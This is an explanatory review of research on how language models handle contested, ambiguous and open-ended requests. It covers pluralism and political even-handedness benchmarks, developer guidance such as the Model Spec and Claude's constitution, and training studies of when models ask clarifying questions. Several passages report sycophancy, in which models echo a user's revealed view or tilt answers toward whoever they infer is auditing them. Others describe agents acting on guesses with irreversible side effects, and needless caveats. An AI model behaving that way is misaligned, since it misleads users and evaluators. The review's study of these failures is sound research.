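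These scores look worse than they are, because the test measures whether people feel represented, which takes more than a mention of their view. On gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints, and seven of the eight models covered none of them. The exception was OpenAI's o4-mini, which satisfied two groups containing about two-thirds of the participants. The other seven probably set out several positions, but someone who wanted stricter laws might have given a 3 to an answer that spent half its length on gun rights.

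The groups can also be very small. Each question had about 60 participants (1,208 × 3 ÷ 60), and on the firing of government workers the procedure split them into 19 groups. Some groups contained a single person. On universal basic income, DeepSeek V3 covered one of six viewpoints, and under 2% of participants held it, which must mean one person. The groups also overlap, since people approved of 49% of the statements from other groups, compared with 85% of those from their own. A model that misses a few of these viewpoints may therefore not have left out much.

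Poole-Dayan and colleagues later scored three newer models on the political questions, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge to predict how people would have rated them. Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 scored 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro came last of all the models at 0.19, but these figures are rough guesses. The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the judge's scores and people's scores, but they calculated it by replacing one model's human ratings at a time, which keeps most of the ranking fixed. If we rank all eight models by the judge's predictions, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. It rises to 0.68 without Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge put first and people put seventh.

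Developers may be able to raise coverage through training. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to present several views. An earlier system needed separate models for different communities and another to merge their answers.

### When the user reveals a view

Models can also cover fewer opinions when the user has revealed a belief. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) found this in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*. They split the comments in about 1,200 Reddit threads into single opinions, grouped the similar ones and checked how many of these opinions appeared in models' answers to the same questions.

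Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the user wanted. If someone writes "I think children owe their parents care. Help me make the case", a one-sided answer is good steering. If they write "I think children owe their parents care, but what do others think?", the same answer is *sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they already believe. Many requests fall somewhere in between, and a model has to guess whether to argue for the stated view or treat it as background.

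A test that measures only the overall spread of answers can miss sycophancy. Suppose half of a model's users reveal that they favour a policy, half reveal that they oppose it, and the model agrees with everyone. Its answers split 50 to 50, matching its users, but no user has been shown a view they didn't already hold. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) makes this argument and concludes that a test has to examine the answers each user gets, given what that user has said.

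Reviewers of Mundada and colleagues' paper pointed out weaknesses in the Reddit study before publication. Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and one reviewer objected that the method mostly treats an opinion found in a few comments the same as a very popular one. The senior reviewer also asked for evidence that people would see the higher-scoring answers as more pluralistic. The researchers replied that they would present the results as specific to Reddit, and that extra checks had not changed their findings.

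### Tests of political even-handedness

AI companies have their own reasons to measure how models handle contested questions. In July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors, and Fortune (2025) reported that accusations of bias had become a serious business risk. OpenAI published such a test in October, and Anthropic did in November.

Anthropic's test, which it describes in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), uses pairs of requests that take opposite sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. There are 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Some ask for a persuasive essay, while others ask for a story, a joke, an evaluation of the evidence or the model's opinion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the answers on three points:

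- **Even-handedness:** whether both requests got equally helpful answers, with similar depth and strength of evidence.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether an answer acknowledged the other side.
- **Refusals:** whether the model declined to help.

| Model | Even-handedness | Tested with its developer's standing instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
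| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Even-handedness, as measured here, is close to a test of steerable pluralism. A model that wrote two equally committed essays for opposite sides would score very well, even if neither essay mentioned the other side. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35% and Grok 4 in 34%. Refusals were rare, from almost none for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

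The last column matters because Claude had standing instructions to be even-handed, and Anthropic says such instructions can make an appreciable difference. GPT-5 might have scored higher with the instructions it has in ChatGPT. But Gemini came first without any, so the instructions don't explain the whole ranking.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests only OpenAI's models, using about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics. In the neutral version on immigration, the user asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. In the strongly conservative version, the user says the country is "being invaded" and asks why it doesn't use the military. In the strongly liberal one, the user asks why "we" are funding "racist border militarization". GPT-5 graded each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's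 view, amplifying it, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing without good reason.

Bias scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Of the two older models, GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. Neutral and mildly slanted questions caused few problems, but emotionally charged ones caused more, especially those with a liberal slant.

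OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 1,000 were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that one political response in ten was biased. OpenAI attributes the low figure partly to how rarely people ask politically slanted questions.

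### Independent criticism and a test with human raters

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that the company tests are proprietary and opaque, cover only the liberal–conservative divide in the United States, don't use human ratings, and lack rigorous definitions of "bias", "balance" and "neutral".

The criticism that such tests are opaque does not fit Anthropic's well, because the company published its questions and grader instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias, that it tested mainly US politics, and that other measures might give different results. OpenAI says it started with US English, and that early results suggest the same kinds of bias appear in other regions.

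The most serious criticism is the lack of human ratings. Anthropic in effect replies that models grade more consistently than people. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of even-handedness judgements, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. But two models can agree because they make the same mistakes. They also disagreed most about Llama 4, which had by far the lowest score. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Anthropic still tests for even-handedness regularly, and a 2026 system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, has a section on it.

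*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) also argues that a single score from any test of this kind combines the model's own leaning, its adjustment to the person it infers is asking, and any slant in the questions. A model that infers a left-leaning researcher is testing it may give left-leaning answers. The paper suggests varying the asker's identity and reporting how much the score changes. OpenAI's five versions of each question partly do this, because a charged question reveals the asker's politics.

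Stray and colleagues also built their own test around a definition of neutrality that people's ratings can check. Suppose a question divides people into supporters and opponents of a policy, and a model could give any of these answers:

| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 35% |
| B | 66% | 62% |
| C | 55% | 55% |

Both sides approve of answer C equally, but both prefer B, so the definition rules C out. Of the remaining answers, B has the smaller approval gap, so it is the neutral one. A bland refusal that both sides disliked equally would fail for the same reason as C.

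Researchers took 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion and gun control, and drew ten questions on each, ranging from neutral to highly charged, from Reddit posts. Five models answered the questions in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a "balanced" answer, which had a short paragraph per side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. 7,434 people gave their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each issue, without knowing which model had written it.

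The balanced answers met the definition most often, and the two sides' approval of them differed by less than 5% on average. People only slightly preferred answers that took their own side, approving of balanced answers less than 10% less. The usual answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama got more approval from liberals on average. Grok's answers did not, though their lean varied by issue.

These results seem to conflict with OvertonBench, where people often felt poorly represented. This may be partly because the questions differ, since people can approve of an answer as fair while feeling that it only half represents them. Stray and colleagues also divided people into two sides, so their test can't show whether someone with a third position felt left out. And because approval doesn't measure accuracy, an answer could please both sides by omitting a fact that embarrasses both.

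Poole-Dayan and colleagues suspect a trade-off between covering many views and seeming neutral. In an earlier study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, people judged the political slant of answers, and the models they saw as more slanted tended to have higher coverage (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality). The comparison included only seven models, so the correlation could easily be due to chance.

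### How similar answers to open-ended requests are

Many open-ended requests have nothing to do with values. A thousand people who ask for a slogan could each get a different good one. *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), tests whether language models give such varied answers.

The researchers took 37,426 short English requests from WildChat and had GPT-4o decide which ones allowed more than one valid response. It marked 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as closed-ended, so about 75% of the sorted requests were open-ended, close to the 76% that Malaviya and colleagues found. Ambiguous requests were rewritten to make them clear, so this collection is of little use for studying how models handle requests with several meanings.

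They then sorted the open-ended requests into 6 broad types and 17 narrower ones, and some requests fit several types. Creative writing was the largest type, at 58.0%. Others included explaining a concept (23.6%), developing a skill (23.5%), analysis and interpretation (22.6%), hypothetical scenarios (22.2%) and brainstorming (15.2%).

For the main test, more than 70 models answered 100 of these requests 50 times each, with settings that encourage variety. To compare two answers, the researchers converted each into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored how similar the embeddings were, with 1 meaning identical.

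In 79% of model-request pairs, the model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as alike, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a line of iPhone cases. Two models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page, but both were versions of Qwen, so this is weak evidence that unrelated models converge.

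In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) ask what a similarity of 0.8 means. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of unrelated answers as a reference point, such as a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what extra oxygen would do to the air. Almost any two answers to the same request are more alike than these unrelated pairs, because they share a topic. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models and compared pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request.

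| Pairs of answers | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| To different requests | about 0.05% |
| To the same request, with different ideas | 20–32% |
| To the same request, any ideas | 61% |

So the effect is smaller but still present, since pairs in the original study exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The evidence that different models converge is weakened more, because pairs with different ideas have a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the least similar pairs of models.

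The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. On a chart, the answers formed two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues used a model to label what each original answer compared time to, and found a river in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%. This undermines the description of two clusters but makes the answers look even more uniform. Time also produced some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics they tried.

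Neither study shows that people would do better. Rivers are a very old metaphor for time, and many people would probably choose one too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) does compare models' writing with individual human responses, to find events, relationships and ways of expressing things that models fail to produce.

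Rewording the request helps somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a judge could classify. The number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise. Schaeffer and colleagues present these results as evidence against a claim they quote from Jiang and colleagues, that the solution has to come from training. The published text of Jiang and colleagues' paper, *Artificial Hivemind*, makes the milder claim that training is one part of a broader approach.

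How much similarity matters depends on the request. People who ask how antibiotics work can all get the same good explanation without losing anything, but two café owners on the same street need different names. Answers can also be similar because each one covers the topic well. If a model always explains the same three views on elderly parents, its answers will be very similar. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* reports a similar effect, finding that training makes answers less varied partly because each one combines information that used to be spread over several.

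Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each of several hundred answers, and compared these ratings with scores from reward models and model judges. The scores matched people's average ratings less well when the answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about them. Some of that drop is inevitable, because nearly equal answers are harder to rank by any measure. The drop still matters for preference training, because a reward model that consistently scores one good slogan above another will push the chat model towards the higher-scoring one.

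### Giving an opinion, declining or surveying the views

When asked about gun control, a model can give its opinion, decline to answer or describe the main positions. The companies' tests favor some of these responses over others. OpenAI's test counts both a personal political opinion and an unjustified refusal as bias, and Anthropic's test counts refusals against a model.

One argument for giving an opinion is that the user asked for one. Another is that a survey of views isn't neutral either, because someone has to choose which views to include, how to order them and how to word them. Fisher and colleagues argue in a 2025 position paper that true political neutrality is impossible. If they are right, an openly stated opinion may be more honest than a slanted survey, because the user can recognize the opinion and discount it.

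The main argument against models giving opinions is that they could influence too many people. Stray and colleagues cite experiments in which talking to a model changed people's political attitudes, sometimes when nobody had intended to persuade them. A newspaper columnist also tries to change readers' minds, and does it more skilfully, but readers can turn to another columnist, whereas a large share of the public uses the same few models. Models also may not have stable opinions to give. Sorensen and colleagues note that models often give advice confidently but inconsistently, and political audits suggest that the views models state change depending on who seems to be asking.

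Declining to answer avoids influencing the user but gives them no help. Anthropic argues that a model which refuses to engage with some arguments fails to respect the user's independence. Surveying different views helps the user think about the question but makes the answer longer. Stray and colleagues add that including one group's view can make another group like the answer less.

The balanced answers lost so little approval that they give some practical support to the philosophical case for setting out the main views, at least on contested political questions. That doesn't carry over to every subjective request. Anthropic has trained Claude to be generally willing to offer opinions, except on subjects such as abortion and gun control. A user who asks which of two poem titles sounds better should probably just get a choice and a reason. Stray and colleagues think the public needs some models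 that people on all sides trust, but not that every model must be neutral.

The main objection to surveys is *false balance*, presenting two sides as equally credible when the facts favour one. Stray and colleagues avoid it by choosing questions about values. They ask whether people favour a carbon tax, but not whether the climate is changing. Real requests often combine values and facts, as in "Why should we pay a carbon tax when the climate isn't even changing?" A good answer would correct the factual claim and then describe the disagreement about the tax.

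Existing tests can penalise answers that are accurate or that satisfy most people. Anthropic's grader checks whether both answers in a pair offer similarly strong evidence, and some of its requests ask what research supports a position. If the research mostly supports one side, an accurate model will give unequal answers and may lose marks, even though Anthropic also wants Claude to be factually accurate. On gay conversion therapy, OvertonBench split about 60 people into 13 groups by viewpoint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet satisfied two groups, which contained 82% of the people, but scored 0.15 on the main measure because it counts every group equally.

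Part of the difficulty is defining a reasonable answer. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if large parts of the population would agree with it, so a popular mistake could qualify. They recognise the risk of false balance and allow developers to add restrictions. One remedy they propose is for the model to state how much support or certainty each answer has. A model would need to report both, since a third of the public may believe something that almost no evidence supports. Models also have trouble judging support. A reviewer of the Reddit study noted that they ranked opinions by popularity inaccurately.

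## What developers tell their models to do

Some developers have published rules that help show whether a model that answers a vague request without asking questions is behaving as its developer intended. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a long document on how their models should behave, and both cover unclear requests and contested questions.

### The documents and how far models follow them

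OpenAI published the first version of its document, the Model Spec, in 2024 and the latest on 29 October 2026. Its post about the revision, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes reorganising the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) mainly for Claude to read. OpenAI wrote the Spec mainly for people, including its own staff, users and policymakers, as *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), sees OpenAI as relying on principles and rules of action and Anthropic as emphasising character and virtue. When a request is unclear, OpenAI therefore tends to set a default and specify who can change it, while Anthropic tends to describe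 what matters and trust Claude to weigh it.

Both documents are good evidence of what the companies intend, but they can't show what the models do. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution's ideals. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, and gives several reasons why a model might depart from it. Training may lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it. It also can't cover every situation, and a model may behave correctly in training for the wrong reasons. For example, a model might learn to ask a clarifying question whenever a message is short. This would look right in training, but the model would then ask for clarification of "What is the capital of France?"

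*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of how well models comply with its Model Spec. Later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance with an earlier version of the Spec. The test uses a small number of examples to cover as many of the Spec's rules as possible, so the overall score is weak evidence of how well models follow any one rule, such as the rule on clarifying questions.

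It would also be unfair to judge older models by the current Spec. GPT-4o hardly ever asked for clarification in Su and Cardie's test, but OpenAI released it long before that version of the Spec.

### Unclear requests in a chat

OpenAI has generally preferred that its models attempt an answer rather than immediately ask a question. The October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec* told the model to give a robust answer or a safe guess if it could, stating its assumptions and asking clarifying questions as appropriate. The 2026 edition keeps much of this approach. According to Mowshowitz, GPT should cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous question, and seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. It should also check with users who might not endorse their request on reflection.

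This order of preference works better for an ambiguous request with a few possible readings than for an incomplete one, which may have no fixed set of answers to cover.

The 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec has a new subsection called "consider context carefully". *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the subsection explains how the model should use the conversation, stored memories and other evidence to understand what someone wants. Mowshowitz adds that GPT shouldn't overgeneralise from this information, use it to override details of the request or reveal anything private. Where possible, GPT should work the information into its answer silently or naturally.

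Using a memory without mentioning it seems sensible for most requests. Someone who has told ChatGPT that they are vegetarian doesn't need a reminder above every recipe. But ChatGPT may be guessing that the memory applies, without telling the user. Suppose it remembers that a user's dog weighs 30 kg, and the user now asks about a dose for a new puppy. If ChatGPT bases the dose on 30 kg and doesn't mention the weight, the user can't easily spot the mistake.

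OpenAI also limits how far GPT should go in working out what someone meant. The 2026 edition warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because this replaces the user's judgement with the model's. If a user is about to send an angry email, GPT can point out that they may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of regret as the user's decision not to send it.

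Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets out less of a procedure. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards. For instance, a programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the rest of the program to keep working and doesn't want it rewritten in another language. The constitution also lists needless caveats among the familiar faults of an over-cautious model, so hedging the answer to every vague request would not satisfy it.

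None of this guidance sets a threshold for asking. Claude has to judge how likely a reading is, how much a mistake would matter and whether the user would mind a question. The earlier calculation of when to ask used roughly the same inputs, but gave them numbers. OpenAI's phrase "as needed" leaves much the same judgement to GPT.

Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in the Spec for having overdetermined answers, which don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An example adds little when a user writes "fix this" and attaches nothing, since the model clearly should ask a question. Examples would help more with requests where one reading is 80% likely, because a model could reasonably either ask or act on that reading.

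### When the model acts on a guess

The rules call for more caution when a model can send messages, spend money or change files. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two principles that the company added in September 2025. The first is that an agent should act only within a scope the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, which covers permitted actions, intermediate goals and costs. The second is that the agent should minimise and disclose irreversible actions, and prefer reversible approaches.

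These principles let a model fill some gaps without asking. In its March 2026 account of the Spec, OpenAI describes agents as filling in details on their own while carefully controlling their effects on the world. They should keep their actions proportionate to the goal and avoid bad surprises, but balance this against finishing the task quickly and well. If a developer tells an agent to "delete the old test data" and two folders match, the agent could move the more likely one somewhere it can be restored from and report what it did. If it can only delete permanently, it should ask.

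The October 2026 revision moved the principle on side effects from the root level, which nobody can override, to the user level, where an explicit user instruction can override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though the answer he got from Claude Opus was that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. A separate root-level rule requires GPT to treat side effects as real unless it has explicit instructions otherwise. This applies even when a task looks like a simulation or a test, so a careless guess isn't justified because the files are probably fake.

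Anthropic pays more attention to the delay that asking can cause. On a long task, an agent that stops for an answer may wait for hours. Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to ask a question while it continues other work, or to make its choices clear and reversible. But it asks for special caution about destructive actions, and says the moment just before one is generally when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

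In the earlier calculation, a long task raises *c*, the penalty for asking, and a destructive action raises *L*, the penalty for a wrong guess. Asking while the work continues lowers *c*, and making a reversible choice lowers *L*. These approaches seem better than a blanket instruction to ask more often, which would be safe but would make agents much less useful.

### Contested and personal questions

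By default, OpenAI tells its models to be objective on contested questions. In the 2025 edition, this meant describing the significant views fairly, giving the strongest arguments for each, and allotting space according to how widely people accept a view and how much evidence supports it. Acceptance and evidence can conflict, and the wording gives no formula for combining them.

OpenAI lets the model adapt its tone or style to hints in the conversation, but users can override the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity only with an explicit instruction. This rule is meant to prevent sycophancy. The model should stay objective when a user reveals a belief, unless the user asks for help arguing for it. OpenAI also promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity through its own hidden instructions in products like ChatGPT.

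Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, under the October 2026 edition, the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. Taking a side could mean writing a persuasive essay for the user or giving the model's own verdict. The difference matters because readers know that a persuasive essay is advocacy but may take a verdict as the considered judgement of a well-informed adviser.

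Anthropic compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who all serve people with deeply opposed views. By default, Claude should offer balanced information on genuinely contested questions, use neutral terms and generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. If someone asks for its view, it can politely decline to share it while acknowledging that it has one. Businesses that build products on Claude can adjust these defaults, for example in a debating app.

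Anthropic's guidance on balance and reticence applies mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, as with the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, as with the shape of the Earth, Anthropic wants Claude to say so plainly, even if some people won't like it. Cases are harder when the two sides disagree about whether the evidence is clear, because Claude has to judge the evidence before it can know whether the guidance on balance applies.

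OpenAI updated its guidance on false or unsupported premises in August 2026, according to its release notes. That guidance would cover questions like the earlier one about a carbon tax, which assumed the climate isn't changing.

Some requests involve values but don't call for a discussion of them. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. Under its rules, the model should write the plan and must not require an ethical justification first.

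### The rules by category

Neither company uses the five labels from Malaviya and colleagues, so fitting the rules to them takes some interpretation.

| Category | OpenAI, October 2026 | Anthropic, January 2026 | Left to the model's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | Cover the readings if possible, and ask as needed | Interpret neither too literally nor too liberally | How likely a reading must be before the model relies on it |
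| Incomplete | Use context and memories, and ask or offer a safer alternative as needed | Work from underlying goals and unstated standards | Which missing details justify a question |
| Subjective | Stay objective unless the user asks for a side | Give balanced information, and don't volunteer opinions on hot-button issues | Which questions are contested, and which are merely matters of taste |
| Open-ended | Use context, with few fixed rules on style | Work from underlying goals and unstated standards | Length, focus and level of detail |
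| Closed-ended | Be truthful about what the model knows and where it is uncertain | State clear facts plainly | How much to add to the answer |

The guidance is most specific for contested questions and least specific for open-ended requests, even though open-ended requests are very common. In October 2026 OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance, which leaves GPT more freedom in how it explains a topic such as antibiotics. Both documents give less attention to personal taste than to politics. For "What book should I read next?", the general advice about context and the user's goals is probably more useful than the rules on neutrality.

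### Two requests under both sets of rules

For the question about the dog's prednisone dose, OpenAI's rules would have GPT look for the dog's weight in the conversation or its memories. If the weight isn't there, GPT should ask for it, because no guess would be safe. It can also explain the calculation, under which a 10 kg dog would get 50 mg. Anthropic's advice leads to nearly the same reply, because the owner wants a correct dose and one based on a made-up weight could harm the dog. If the owner had asked an agent to order the tablets, both companies' rules would favour confirming the weight before paying.

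Both companies' rules call for an account of the main positions on "Should children look after parents in their old age?", but they may diverge if the user then writes "Just tell me what you think". OpenAI's rule appears to let GPT pick a position. Claude would first have to decide whether this is a hot-button issue. If it is, Claude may politely decline. Otherwise, the rule on reticence doesn't stop it from giving an opinion.

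## Training experiments on why models answer instead of asking

A model may label a question ambiguous in one test and answer it without comment in another, so failing to notice ambiguity can't be the only reason models rarely ask for clarification. Researchers have suggested three ways that training might teach a model to answer anyway. Supervised fine-tuning may include too few examples of incomplete requests, raters in preference training may prefer answers to clarifying questions, and reasoning training may reward only a correct final answer. Researchers can check these ideas by comparing copies of a model saved at different stages of training. A stronger test is to change the training and see whether the behaviour changes too.

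### Abstention by type of question

Much of the evidence comes from AbstentionBench. To build it, Kirichenko and colleagues shortlisted 82 existing datasets and kept 17 that include questions a model shouldn't answer directly. They made three more from popular maths and science tests by deleting everything before the final question, leaving questions such as "How many bolts in total does it take?" The 20 datasets contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones so that a model can't do well by always abstaining.

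Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, all from early 2025 or before, and measured how often each one abstained when it should have. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, the model for which they list figures for all six scenarios.

| Scenario | Example | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Stale | The audience score of a television series' latest season | 95% |
| Underspecified intent | When "we" last missed a basketball tournament | 82% |
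| Answer unknown | The host of the 2050 Olympics | 79% |
| Subjective | The most innovative living inventor | 73% |
| Underspecified context | Which of two students wants to study science, when the text doesn't say | 69% |
| False premise | When George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* | 53% |

Larger models did little better. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 66% of the questions on average, and a version about 50 times larger abstained on 68%. GPT-4o reached 69%, and the best model, Qwen2.5 32B, reached 71%. Most models did well on questions whose answers are unknown but were inconsistent on other kinds.

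Some of these figures overstate how well the models do. The "underspecified intent" questions include nonsense such as "doable computer circle forest", where the need for clarification is much easier to spot than in a sensible question with a detail missing. The scoring of subjective questions is also lenient, since a response can pass just by including a caveat.

Underspecified context is the largest scenario, with 12 of the 30 question sets, counting subsets separately. Results within it vary widely. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 91% of school maths problems with their context removed, but on only 53% of graduate science questions. Some models almost never abstained on MediQ, a set of medical questions with all the patient's details removed. The science and medical questions are multiple choice, and a list of options encourages guessing. A dog owner asking about a dose wouldn't supply four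 options, so these sets may exaggerate how often models would guess in a chat.

A model judge decided which responses counted as abstentions, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Its prompt included a label for whether each question called for abstention, with an instruction not to rely much on that label. Seeing the label could have biased some borderline verdicts in the tested models' favour.

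### One model at each stage of training

Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developer released a copy after each training stage, to see where in training the behaviour comes from. Tülu starts from a Llama 3.1 base model and goes through supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and then reinforcement learning on maths and instruction-following tasks whose results a program can check.

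| Stage | Abstained, 8B | Abstained, 70B | Correct on answerable questions, 8B | Correct on answerable questions, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 49% | 42% | 50% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 57% | 65% | 70% |
| After preference training | 53% | 67% | 74% | 79% |
| After checkable rewards | 51% | 66% | 75% | 79% |

These averages combine scenarios with different trends. In most of them, abstention tended to rise during supervised fine-tuning and preference training. For underspecified context, it dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning and ended up lower than in the base model. That drop probably explains why the 8B model's average barely changed at that stage.

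Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data contained few prompts with underspecified context. A detail in their appendix fits this idea. Tülu's training data included part of the CoCoNot dataset, and other parts of CoCoNot supply AbstentionBench questions for every scenario except underspecified context. So Tülu generally improved where its training included similar examples and got worse where it may have had hardly any.

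That pattern supports the explanation based on gaps in the data, but it also means some of the improvement may come from familiarity with one dataset. Underspecified context also differs from the other scenarios in that its questions look like ordinary reading exercises and maths problems, which nearly always come with an answer in training data. The researchers could have tested their suggestion by adding prompts with missing context and training Tülu again, but they didn't.

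Preference training raised abstention by 10 percentage points at both model sizes, which is some evidence against the idea that raters discourage abstention. It doesn't refute the idea, because AbstentionBench counts caveats and answers that cover several readings as abstention. Raters may like a careful answer with a caveat but dislike a reply that only asks a question, and the benchmark doesn't distinguish between them.

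Training with checkable rewards lowered abstention by two points in the smaller model and one in the larger. Kirichenko and colleagues treat this as a surprising degradation, and it led them to study reasoning models. But a change of one or two points between single copies of a model is weak evidence by itself.

### Judging a question by what follows it

Raters in preference training usually judge one reply at a time. Suppose a user asks who won the football, and one reply names a team while the other asks which sport the user means. The answer looks useful straight away, but the value of the question depends on the rest of the conversation, which the rater never sees. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that judging replies this way leads raters to prefer complete but presumptuous answers.

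*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) had earlier found some signs of this in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Questions appeared in 18.35% of the rejected replies and 13.77% of the preferred ones. But the dataset is synthetic, so it can't show what human raters prefer. The replies with questions may also have been worse in other ways.

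Shaikh and colleagues then trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, and saved ten copies during supervised fine-tuning and ten more during preference training. Each copy took the part of the supporter in real conversations with people seeking emotional support. The researchers checked whether the model clarified, followed up or acknowledged what the person had said at the same points as the human supporter. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

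κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*),

where *pₒ* is how often the two agree and *pₑ* is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

Supervised fine-tuning made no clear difference. During preference training, agreement fell steadily for all three behaviours, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89 against the amount of training. But the model didn't clearly ask fewer clarifying questions, which appeared in 0.47% of its replies before preference training and 0.93% afterwards, rates too low to tell apart. The human supporters asked them only 3% of the time, so there are very few cases to compare. Follow-up questions fell from 20% to 16%, while acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%. Preference training therefore seems to have made the model worse at judging when to use these behaviours, and somewhat less likely to ask follow-up questions.

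The researchers also tested Llama models trained on preferences from real people. Together, the three behaviours became less common, by an average of 7.0% or 12.1% depending on the training algorithm. This is better evidence about human raters, although the figures still combine clarifying questions with much more common behaviours.

Zhang and colleagues went further and changed how the preferences were assigned. Their method uses AmbigQA's lists of valid answers. It works as follows, with the snake in the Jungle Book as an example.

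1. The model writes six possible clarifying questions, such as "Which film do you mean?"
2. A simulated user stands in for each valid answer. One wants Sterling Holloway and the other wants Scarlett Johansson, and each replies to the question accordingly.
3. A model answers each user.
4. The question's score is the share of users who get the answer they wanted. "Which film?" scores 1 if the model knows both casts. A direct answer of "Sterling Holloway" scores ½, because it satisfies only one user.
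5. Training makes the higher-scoring response more likely. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

The main comparison was with a standard reward model trained on 3.8 million judgements of single replies, which scored each question without seeing what came next. The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 100, which rises as more of the valid answers are found and falls as wrong ones are included.

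| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, after supervised fine-tuning only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, questions scored by the reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, questions scored by what follows | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Scoring questions by what followed them gave better results for all three models, by about four to six points. Every model in the last three rows always asks, so this shows that the method teaches a model to ask better questions, but it can't show why models don't ask in the first place.

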